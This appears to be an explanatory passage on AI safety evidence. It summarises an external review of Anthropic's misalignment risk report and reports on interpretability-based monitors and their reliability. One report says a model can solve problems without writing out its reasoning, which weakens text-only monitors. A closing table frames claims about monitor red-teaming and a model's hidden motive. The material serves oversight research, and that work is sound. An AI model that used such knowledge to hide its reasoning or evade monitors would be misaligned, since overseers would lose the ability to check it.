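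Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A claim can be correct even if the evidence for it would have looked much the same had the claim been false. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it tested the argument more than the tools. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

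Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Developers may soon need to rely on these tools more. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitors that read only text less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with effectiveness and limits that are "poorly understood".

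With the figures from the earlier examples, a team could word its claims like this:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 random conversations | The failure rate on this product's traffic in these two weeks was below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | Later traffic, attackers, rarer failures |
| No misses in 300 harmful test cases | The miss rate on cases like these is below 1%, with 95% confidence | Kinds of harm missing from the test |
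| A month-long search for inputs that defeat the monitor found none | This search, with these people and resources, found no failure | Better-resourced or more inventive attackers |
| A description of a hidden motive, confirmed by an intervention | The model had this motive in the cases examined | How common it is, and whether there are others |
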